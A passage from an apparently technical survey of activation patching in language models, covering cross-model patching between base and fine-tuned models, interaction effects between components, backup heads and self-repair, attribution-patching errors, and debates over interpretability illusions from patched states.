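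The score is the number of heads that appear in both the chosen and the true set, divided by the number that appear in either. With three heads in each set, getting one wrong gives 0.5. In the simplest version, choosing the heads whose activations changed most scored a perfect 1.00. Greedy patching, which adds whichever head raises the score most given those already patched, averaged 0.90 over five training runs.

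In a harder version, Asiaee copied the fine-tuned heads into three decoys and scaled the decoys' output down to a twentieth of its size. The decoys' activations changed a lot but had little effect on the answer. Greedy patching still scored 0.80, while choosing by the size of the activation change fell to 0.48 and random choice scored 0.08.

These results favor patching, but less clearly than it seems from the averages. The standard errors are 0.12 and 0.15, so five runs are limited evidence of the gap. More importantly, the language model experiments rank components by their individual effects instead of using greedy patching, which would take a lot of compute with hundreds of components. In the harder version, ranking by individual effects scored 0.64 with a standard error of 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from 0.48.

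### Five components out of 408

For the main experiments, Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on 1,024 examples from each of three question sets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA has the biomedical questions also used with the larger Pythia-1.4B. Asiaee did three training runs for each task. The candidates were 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Asiaee ranked them on one set of 500 examples and measured recovery on another 500.

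| Task | Lift (nats per token) | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.21 | 22% | 34% | 69% |
| MMLU | 3.82 | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 | 92% | 103% | 102% |

On MMLU and PubMedQA, about 1% of the components recovered nearly all of the lift or slightly more than all of it. Patching all 408 components recovered between 99.7% and 101.3% on every task, so leaving the input and output matrices unpatched made little difference. The ranking used a shortcut that tested components in groups, but exact individual scores gave similar results, with five components recovering 42%, 97% and 98%.

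The choice of components mattered most on GSM8K. Averaged over all set sizes up to 30% of the components, recovery was about 83% when components were ranked by patching, 44% when they were chosen at random, and −39% when they were chosen by the size of their activation change. The real models thus look more like the synthetic test with decoys than the one without.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model showed the same concentration on PubMedQA. The five MLP blocks described earlier recovered 94%, five components chosen by exact scores recovered 88%, and five random components recovered 4%. These results come from a single training run, although rankings from two halves of the ranking data agreed closely (correlation 0.98).

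On PubMedQA, patching only the attention heads of the 410M model recovered 103% of the lift, and so did patching only the MLP blocks. Either type of component can deliver the whole lift, so the top five are one sufficient set among several, and we can't conclude that the biomedical training is located in a few MLP blocks. Asiaee allows for this by not requiring the set to be unique.

The GSM8K results are stranger. Patching the heads alone recovered 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning, but patching all 24 MLP blocks alone gave −161%, so it made the base model worse by more than fine-tuning had improved it. Yet MLP blocks were nearly all of the top five components by exact individual score. Evidently, blocks that help when patched one at a time can do harm when patched together, unless the heads change too.

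### What the patches restored

The score again includes the token that marks the end of the answer, which accounts for 89% of the lift on MMLU. A patch that only made the base model stop after one letter, without affecting which letter it produced, would therefore recover 89% of the lift, compared with the 93% that the five components recovered. The final token's share is 62% on PubMedQA and 6% on GSM8K, where answers are much longer.

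What remains after removing the final token isn't subject knowledge either. The fine-tuned model's average loss on the MMLU answer letter was 1.43 nats, slightly worse than the 1.38 it would have got by ignoring the questions and assigning each letter its overall frequency. On PubMedQA, its loss was 2.70, compared with 0.93 for the same baseline, because the model had become very confident that the answer was yes. That was the answer in about 93% of its training examples but just over half of the test questions.

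Accuracy confirms this. It rose from 22.7% to 23.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and from 2.0% to 3.5% on GSM8K. It rose more on PubMedQA, from 40.4% to 54.1%, but the fine-tuned model answered yes to 99.7% of the questions and would have done just as well by always answering yes.

Patching may still have correctly located what training changed, which was mainly when to stop and which answer to favor. But the evidence that the change is concentrated in a few components is strongest where the model learned something very simple. On GSM8K, the task with the richest answers, five components recovered only a third of the lift. Some of that may also be formatting, because the fine-tuned model put the expected marker before its final number in 97% of its solutions and the base model never did.

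The located components also vary more on MMLU than the recovery figures suggest. The top eight from different training runs overlapped by only 0.21 on average on MMLU, compared with 0.78 on the other two tasks. Ranking components by their effect on MMLU accuracy gave an order unrelated to the ranking by log-probability, but accuracy was at chance, so there was little effect to rank.

None of the three tasks concerns safety. Refusals often begin with the same few words, so learning to refuse may be more like learning when to stop than like learning mathematics. If so, a few patches might recover much of the refusal behavior, but that is a guess these experiments can't support. High recovery also doesn't show that the same components are good places to train, which Asiaee tested separately.

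### Gains in accuracy

Two other studies from 2026 avoid the problem with the final token by scoring whether answers are correct. Todd, Haklay and colleagues, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June. The base model answered 36.3% correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter raised this to 71.9%. A second adapter, trained only to tidy up the model's internal representation of the numbers, reached 73.3%.

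The researchers then patched part of the residual stream at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, and they replaced only the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. This raised the base model's accuracy to 65.5% with the first adapter and 68.9% with the second, recovering 82% and 88% of the lift. Patching 16 random directions left accuracy at 36.5%.

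Patching the 16 directions seems mainly to supply a better estimate of the sum of the starting month's number and the number of months to add. For four months after June, that sum is 6 + 4 = 10. When the researchers replaced each patched value with its average over all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 62.9% and 60.5%. Averages over questions with the same starting month, or the same number of months to add, worked much worse.

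Patching in only the circular patterns that the model uses to represent the two numbers raised the base model's accuracy to just 37.3%. Looking at the activations alone would have suggested a different answer, because training had visibly sharpened these patterns and the second adapter had been trained to sharpen them.

This result has two limits. Todd and colleagues found the 16 directions using the same questions on which they measured accuracy, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. Also, each adapter changed only one MLP block, in layer 3 or 4. By the exact result, patching that block at every token would reproduce the fine-tuned model completely. The patch at layer 18 located where the improved information passes through the network, about 14 layers after the weights that training changed.

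In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which training changed every layer. Qwen3-8B can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (direct mode). Reinforcement learning in direct mode raised its accuracy on 90 competition mathematics problems from 17% to 43%. The researchers suspected that the model was mostly reverting to its thinking mode.

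To test this, they compared the original model's activations on the same text in the two modes and extracted eight directions per layer that separate them. Resetting the trained model's activations along those directions to their original values removed 75% of the gain. Copying the trained model's values into the original model transferred a considerable part of it. Noising and denoising therefore gave consistent results. Zhu and colleagues also chose the directions without looking at the trained model, so they couldn't have picked them to fit the result. This is probably the best evidence that patching can explain a real improvement after widespread changes, although here patching identifies a property of the activations and not a particular component.

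### When late changes work on their own

The case is strongest if a located change also works without the other changes from training. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and measuring how strongly the combination preferred the fine-tuned model's next token to the base model's.

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Swapping in its late layers raised the score by 3.43 logits when the early layers came from the base model and by 3.28 logits when they came from OpenMath2, so carry-over holds almost exactly even though the change is large.

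Models fine-tuned to follow instructions behaved differently. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, swapping in the tuned model's late layers raised the score by 2.44 logits when the early layers also came from the tuned model, but by only 0.76 when they came from the base model. More than two thirds of the effect therefore depended on how training had changed the early layers. These are also the models closest to a safety-trained assistant.

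Two models can learn the same answers and still differ in whether a late change works on its own, so the difference isn't simply between mathematics and instructions. In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as plain text or JSON. One model in each pair received the request in ordinary language, and the other learned a made-up code for each format. Learning the codes made the late layers more dependent on the early ones, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers who locate a change in late layers can test for this dependence without further training by repeating the swap after the base model's early layers.

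## The case that component effects cannot be separated

Zhou found that late layers can add much more to a score when they follow fine-tuned early layers than when they follow base ones. The same kind of dependence can arise with just two components. Suppose a model's output is the product of two activations, u × v. In the base model both are 1, so the output is 1. In the fine-tuned model u is 2 and v is 3, so the output is 6, a lift of 5 over the base model.

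Patching the fine-tuned u into the base model gives 2 × 1 = 2, a gain of 1. Patching v gives 1 × 3 = 3, a gain of 2. A researcher could also start from the fine-tuned model and restore one base value at a time. Restoring u gives 1 × 3 = 3, a loss of 3, and restoring v gives 2 × 1 = 2, a loss of 4.

| Method | u | v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch into the base model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove from the fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 7 |
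| Average of the two | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Two points of the lift appear only when u and v change together. Patching each component into the base model separately misses these points, so the sum of the two effects is 2 points too low. Removing each change separately from the fine-tuned model counts them twice, so the sum is 2 points too high.

The averages add up to the lift. They are Shapley values, a game theory measure that averages what each component adds over every order in which the components could be added. But averaging only divides the joint effect between components, here giving one point each to u and v. No patch of u alone changes the output by 2, so the average gives the wrong prediction for both experiments. Computing exact Shapley values for the 408 components in Asiaee's models would also require a hybrid run for each of 2⁴⁰⁸ subsets.

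### What noising includes and denoising leaves out

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem affects ordinary patching between two prompts. A component M adds its output to the residual stream, and everything else in the stream passes around M by a route the paper calls the bypass. A patch changes M but not the bypass, and later layers may not simply add the two together.

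Write Y(r, m) for the output, where r is the state of the rest of the model and m is the state of M. Each is 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

so the noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because the change travels only through M. If we treat the fine-tuned values in the product example as clean, the noising effect of u is 3, its pure effect is 1 and the interaction is 2.

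This equation is true by definition, and "pure" can be misleading because neither denoising nor noising gives an effect that belongs to M alone. Denoising also measures M against a particular background, the corrupted one. If we swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the old noising effect would become the pure effect, with its sign reversed.

Patching activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model is a form of denoising, so the scores for single components leave out the interaction between components, although the lift includes it.

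### When the interaction is small

The more useful result is a bound on the interaction. Let δ_M be the difference between M's clean and corrupted activations, and δ_B the same difference for the bypass. The four outputs above are then the values of one function at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. The interaction measures how much the slope along one side changes as we move along the other, which depends on the function's second derivatives:

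interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C

H is the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the parallelogram, and C is the greatest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. In the product example, the two differences have sizes 1 and 2 and the curvature is 1, so the bound is 2, which equals the interaction.

The interaction is zero if M or its bypass has the same value in both runs. It is also zero if the effects of M and the bypass add up, however much their values differ between the runs. The effects add up whenever the later layers compute a straight-line (affine) function of the stream.

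Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models, once by noising and once by denoising, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
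| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings matched most closely when the clean and corrupted prompts were most alike. The agreement prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. Using unrelated names changes the prompt in a more basic way than swapping two names, because the corrupted prompt no longer repeats any name.

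Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers that a compiler has built to run a known program. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. These models store each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly add. A method that does well on these benchmarks may still do poorly on a trained model.

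### Heads that help in one background and not in another

The detailed results come from GPT-2 small, on 1,000 Mary and John prompts paired with prompts that use unrelated names. Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) is one of three Name Movers, which copy the unrepeated name to the output. Its pure effect is 2.575 logits, the largest of all 144 heads, but its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks 12th. The interaction of −2.281 cancels most of the pure effect, apparently because the rest of the circuit, when working normally, makes up for much of the loss.

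The estimated effect of another Name Mover, L9H6, even changes sign between the two methods. Denoising it improves the score by 1.085, but noising it also improves the score, by 0.473. The head ranks second by one method and 142nd by the other.

Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. L5H5 has a pure effect of 0.020 and a noising effect of 1.082, because its information is useful only when other heads are also processing the clean prompt. Nine heads with this kind of role rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising. This is worrying for cross-model patching, because a component that training changed to support other changed components could have almost no effect when patched into the base model alone.

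Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a group of components is the sum of the components' individual effects plus a separate term for every subset of two or more components. A group of five has 26 such terms, and single-component scores don't measure any of them.

The clearest example comes from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task. Replacing the outputs of those 26 heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger intervention did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result is not an artifact of averaging. The effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on the state of the circuit. They raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted.

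The effect of a single head can also change sign when other heads are corrupted. L10H7 normally works against the correct name, lowering the score by 1.25. Corrupting one earlier head halves this reduction, and corrupting the three Name Movers turns it into an increase of 0.27.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues had already found that some heads seem to matter only after others fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three Name Movers changes the original 2.57 margin between the two names by just 0.28. They also found that removing the Name Movers together with eight documented backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

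Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be found by scoring components one at a time in the intact model. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component, and removing either one alone has no effect. The two can be told apart only after the main component is removed.

Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's effect with and without the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when those heads are removed. A randomly chosen documented backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score taken from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method's main limitation is therefore that the researcher must already know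 the main components.

It is less clear which heads are really backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at the four documented backups that behave most like Name Movers, and found that three of them had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Other backups did respond, with L10H2's effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 and L11H2 going from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Wang and colleagues had picked the eight documented backups for their direct effect after the Name Movers were removed, without requiring that the effect had grown. The studies also removed heads differently. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with activations from another prompt, so a head may count as a backup under one kind of removal and not under another.

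### Self-repair

Backup heads are one case of self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage from an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

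After the intervention, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the preferred answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the intervention. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the logit had lost. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups might arise from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

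Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they replaced the outputs of individual heads, in several model families and on ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

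Perhaps 30% of this repair involved no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

### Backups or counterweights?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most self-repair occurs because some later components always oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. On this account, when a researcher removes the signal, the opposition goes too, which looks like a repair even though the components aren't responding to damage.

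They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. To tell a counterweight from a backup that switches on, they gradually moved the signal from these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer. A backup would stay flat and then jump, while a counterweight would change linearly. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably in proportion to it, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the response at settings in between fairly well.

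A small example shows why this matters for patching. Suppose the output is c + r, and r = 1 − 0.8c. Normally c = 1, so r = 0.2 and the output is 1.2. Setting c to 0 raises r to 1, so the output falls by only 0.2. Setting only r to 0 also lowers the output by 0.2. Setting both to 0 lowers it by 1.2, three times the sum of the separate drops. So r looks just like a dormant backup, although both equations are linear and nothing in them switches on.

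In this example, c changes the value that r takes when it is unpatched, but forcing r to a fixed value has the same effect for any value of c. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 always adds 0.3. Self-repair is therefore compatible with carry-over for patches that supply a fixed value, as cross-model patches do.

Self-repair may not always work this way. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question in the four large models, and chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight lines also hold only within the normal range of the signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results from removing ten heads that retrieve information, one at a time, from a small model, Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more as the removals went on, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the removed heads' direct input to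 the backups did not make the backups respond, so the backups seem to react to changes that reach them by other routes.

### Redundant causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these difficulties to overdetermination, a familiar problem in the philosophy of causation. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so someone who tested the causes by removing one at a time would conclude that neither rock mattered.

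If Suzy's rock instead arrives first, Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, and Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. Preemption is easier to study than overdetermination because a researcher can find the main component, remove it, and look for what takes over. When an effect is overdetermined, removing single components doesn't show where to start.

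Mueller recommends testing both whether removing a component stops a behavior and whether adding it produces the behavior. The second test works for the two rocks thrown at a bottle, since either one is enough to break an intact bottle. It would miss a component that matters only in combination with others. For example, if the output is the product of u and v and both start at zero, changing only one of them leaves the output at zero.

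Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes on one output usually add up. Asiaee's biomedical experiment offers a possible case, since patching either the attention heads or the MLP blocks alone recovered the whole lift. But unpatched MLP blocks still recompute their outputs from the patched heads, and vice versa, so the two groups may be successive steps on one route, as in the earlier chain example. A researcher could test this by restoring each group's base activations in the fine-tuned model. If the heads and the MLP blocks are separate sufficient causes, restoring either group alone should remove little of the lift.

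### What single patches cannot distinguish

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask which explanations a set of patches could distinguish if the measurements were perfect. Their starting point is that a researcher who patches one component at a time doesn't choose the state of the others.

Suppose component B reads from component A and copies it, so that b = a, and that both are 0 on the clean prompt. Consider two theories of how the output depends on them:

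y = a + b

y = a + b + 5a(b − a)

Patching A to 1 makes B recompute to 1, and both theories predict 2. Patching B to 1 leaves A at 0, and both predict 1. The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, and single patches produce only such states, so no number of them can distinguish the theories. But if we patch A to 1 and B to 3 together, the first theory predicts 4 and the second predicts 14.

Kadu and colleagues count how many theories single patches leave open in this way. They describe each component's output by one number and treat every cubic polynomial in those numbers as a possible theory. With two components, a cubic has 10 coefficients, and single patches fix 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, single patches fix 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% undetermined. For 408 components, the same calculation gives more than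 99.9%.

These percentages are the share of possible formulas that the data cannot rule out, not the chance that a real network uses one of them. They also apply only when every connection between components is linear. If B's value depends on A through the kind of normalisation that transformers use, single patches miss only terms of degree five and above. If it depends on A through a softmax, the function that attention uses to weight tokens, single patches miss no polynomial.

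In real networks, single patches seem to provide some evidence about interactions between components, but usually not much. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic theories. But in 171 of those runs, patching both components together made the interaction that the connection itself predicted more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as single patches did.

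### Testing whether an effect carries over

The same paper proposes a direct test. To find out whether B's effect survives a change in A, the researcher computes

T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

If T is zero, changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the product example, T is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. T measures the interaction between two chosen components, while the similar formula given earlier measures the interaction between a component and its bypass. To change only A, the researcher must hold B at its original value, because B would otherwise be recomputed. Ordinary patching leaves out both this run and the one in which both components change.

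Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small. A was one of the earlier heads that steer Name Movers away from the repeated name, and B was a Name Mover. In the median run, T was only 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. On 24 new prompts, T again stayed within limits the researchers had registered in advance. Although the same paper shows why one shouldn't assume that a head's effect carries over, this result is the best evidence here that it can.

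Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory. Their registered plan also required a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, but the values of T for most of those heads were too small to separate clearly from rounding error. The 2.62% is an average within each run, and the largest value in a run was typically 17.4% of the Name Mover's effect.

A more serious limit is the test's scope. Wang and colleagues think the earlier heads work by changing what the Name Movers write, but the test sets the Name Mover's output to fixed values, which excludes this influence by design. The test also changes only one earlier head at a time, whereas L9H9's interaction of −2.281 is with everything else that differs between two prompts. Interactions between particular pairs can be small even when a head's interaction with the rest of the model is large.

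Forcing is the relevant case for cross-model patching, however, because the researcher supplies fixed activations. A researcher could therefore run the same test on two components that fine-tuning changed. With 408 components there are 83,028 pairs, so it makes more sense to test only the pairs that a claim relies on.

### Errors from gradient shortcuts

Even testing single components is slow in a large model, so researchers often use attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of every component from one backward pass, by multiplying the gradient of the score by the change in each component's activation. The estimates are accurate if the score changes linearly with the activation.

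Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the error is approximately

½ · δ · H · δ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. This error is separate from the interaction. In the product example, the gradient gives the exact effect of patching u alone, and the interaction remains. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranked 27th by this method when it should have ranked 7th.

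Using more prompts may not make attribution patching more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for a component tend to recur from prompt to prompt and often share a sign, so they don't average out. Correcting them with a few exact patches reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions. But each corrected score still describes a single component, so the scores don't show how components combine.

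### From two prompts to two models

Vaidyanathan et al. and Kadu et al. both compared prompts within a single model. Applying their results to comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version is an inference, but there are good reasons to expect interactions to be harder to rule out in those comparisons.

The bound on the interaction grows with the change in the component and the change in everything around it. If both changes double, the bound at least quadruples, and it may grow further because the maximum curvature is taken over a larger region. When two prompts go through the same model, their activations are identical before the first token that differs, because a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. After full fine-tuning, almost every component can differ at every token, and these differences can build up from layer to layer.

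The fine-tuned model's later layers also differ from the base model's, and the bound doesn't account for this. In the toy model discussed earlier, changing A had different effects in the base and fine-tuned models even though both were linear. Two prompts in a single linear model would show no interaction.

A looser bound doesn't mean the interaction is large. Fine-tuning might move activations less than a new name does, or move them mostly in directions where the later layers are nearly linear. The existing measurements between models are mixed. Zhou found almost no dependence on the background for the mathematics model and a strong dependence for the instruction-tuned ones.

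Asiaee's results on school mathematics suggest that the joint effect can be even larger. Patching the attention heads alone recovered 74% of the lift and patching the MLP blocks alone recovered −161%, for a sum of −87%. Patching everything recovered about 100%, so the joint term is about 187% of the lift. Some of this may come from heads and MLP blocks affecting each other in sequence, as in the chain example. Either way, it would be wrong to divide the improvement into a share for the heads and a share for the MLP blocks.

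Researchers can check whether a set of components depends on the rest of the model for its effect, and they don't need to test every combination to do so. After finding the set by patching its fine-tuned activations into the base model, they can patch its base activations into the fine-tuned model. If the gain from the first patch and the loss from the second are about equal, the set has much the same effect in both models. If they differ, a single recovery figure leaves out part of the set's effect, and the paper should report both the gain and the loss.

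## The case that patched states are unrealistic

The assumption that patched states are realistic matters because a network in an unusual state may reach the expected answer through a pathway it doesn't normally use. Researchers have built small networks in which this happens and have since looked for it in language models.

### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed the best-known example. They patched a single direction within an activation and left the rest of it alone. If a is the donor's activation, b is the recipient's, and v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

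b + ((a − b) · v) v

Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values and then adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output is always x, and h₃ carries it. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input, so it is dormant.

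Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching h₁ alone doesn't change the output, which doesn't depend on h₁. Patching h₂ alone doesn't either, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. But patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes, does change the output. The difference has a component of 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

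The patched output exactly matches the donor's because the patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which never happens on an ordinary input. This direction therefore only appears to carry the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces a desired output. They searched inside the layer 8 MLP block, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This block computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the directions in its hidden layer are disconnected.

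| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would leave the two names tied. The direction in the MLP block has little effect without its disconnected part, while the one in the residual stream barely depends on its own. The researchers still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

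They recommend patching the residual stream where possible. Everything earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch there.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They think these directions are just part of how the network represents information. They also argue that the main test, removing the disconnected part of a direction, would rule out good explanations.

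Their example is h₃ in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, one fifth of the way to 5, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

However, this result depends on leaving the vector short. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling it to that length makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore makes h₃ look better, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would look worse. The toy network doesn't support the test either, because the direction that used the dormant value also gives 5 after rescaling. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so every connected part points the same way. GPT-2's MLP block has hundreds of such directions, so the test can be informative there.

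Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. A direction that flips 4.2% of answers is weak evidence, and they report figures around 85% in their own work on another model. The logit difference can also fall by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, it halves when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share a job, so three components with a 46.7% effect each would be enough to flip the answer.

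The two groups mostly agree on the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found a strong direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost nothing in the MLP block. The groups disagree about whether heads and MLP blocks are the right units. If we are free to redraw the boundaries between components, we can describe the toy network in a way that makes the suspicious direction the natural one. But a researcher who reports that a particular MLP block carries some information has already accepted the usual boundaries, so the dormant pathway is a real problem for that claim.

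### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often three intervention methods produce unusual activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as sums of learned features. The third is a version of DAS.

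For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from ordinary activations than two sets of ordinary activations were from each other. The measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud.

A patch can combine two ordinary values into a state that isn't ordinary, and some divergence of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose a model's ordinary activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which lies outside. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates always contains such combinations.

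They call divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, as the toy network ignores h₁. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning some part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, a layer receives four numbers and one of its units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has two ordinary inputs, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. The network now classifies the input as A, but only because of a unit that contributes nothing when the network classifies real class A inputs.

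A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value and a third answer, C. The patched network still answers A when the context value is below 0.75, but switches to C above that. An unpatched network would not answer C at any value below 1. A researcher who tested only low values would miss the switch to C.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway doesn't refute the claim that a patch is sufficient to change the answer, but it does refute the claim that the model normally produces the answer the way it does under the patch.

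To reduce divergence, the paper adds a term to the training of DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss. Let p be the patched activation and t the average of ordinary activations that have the properties the patch is meant to produce. The loss is

½‖p − t‖² − ½ cos(p, t)

so it is lowest when p is close to t and points the same way. With a small weight on this term, patched activations in a 7-billion-parameter model moved closer to ordinary ones without any loss of accuracy. In a small synthetic task, training on a modified version of the loss alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches also worked better on classes left out of training.

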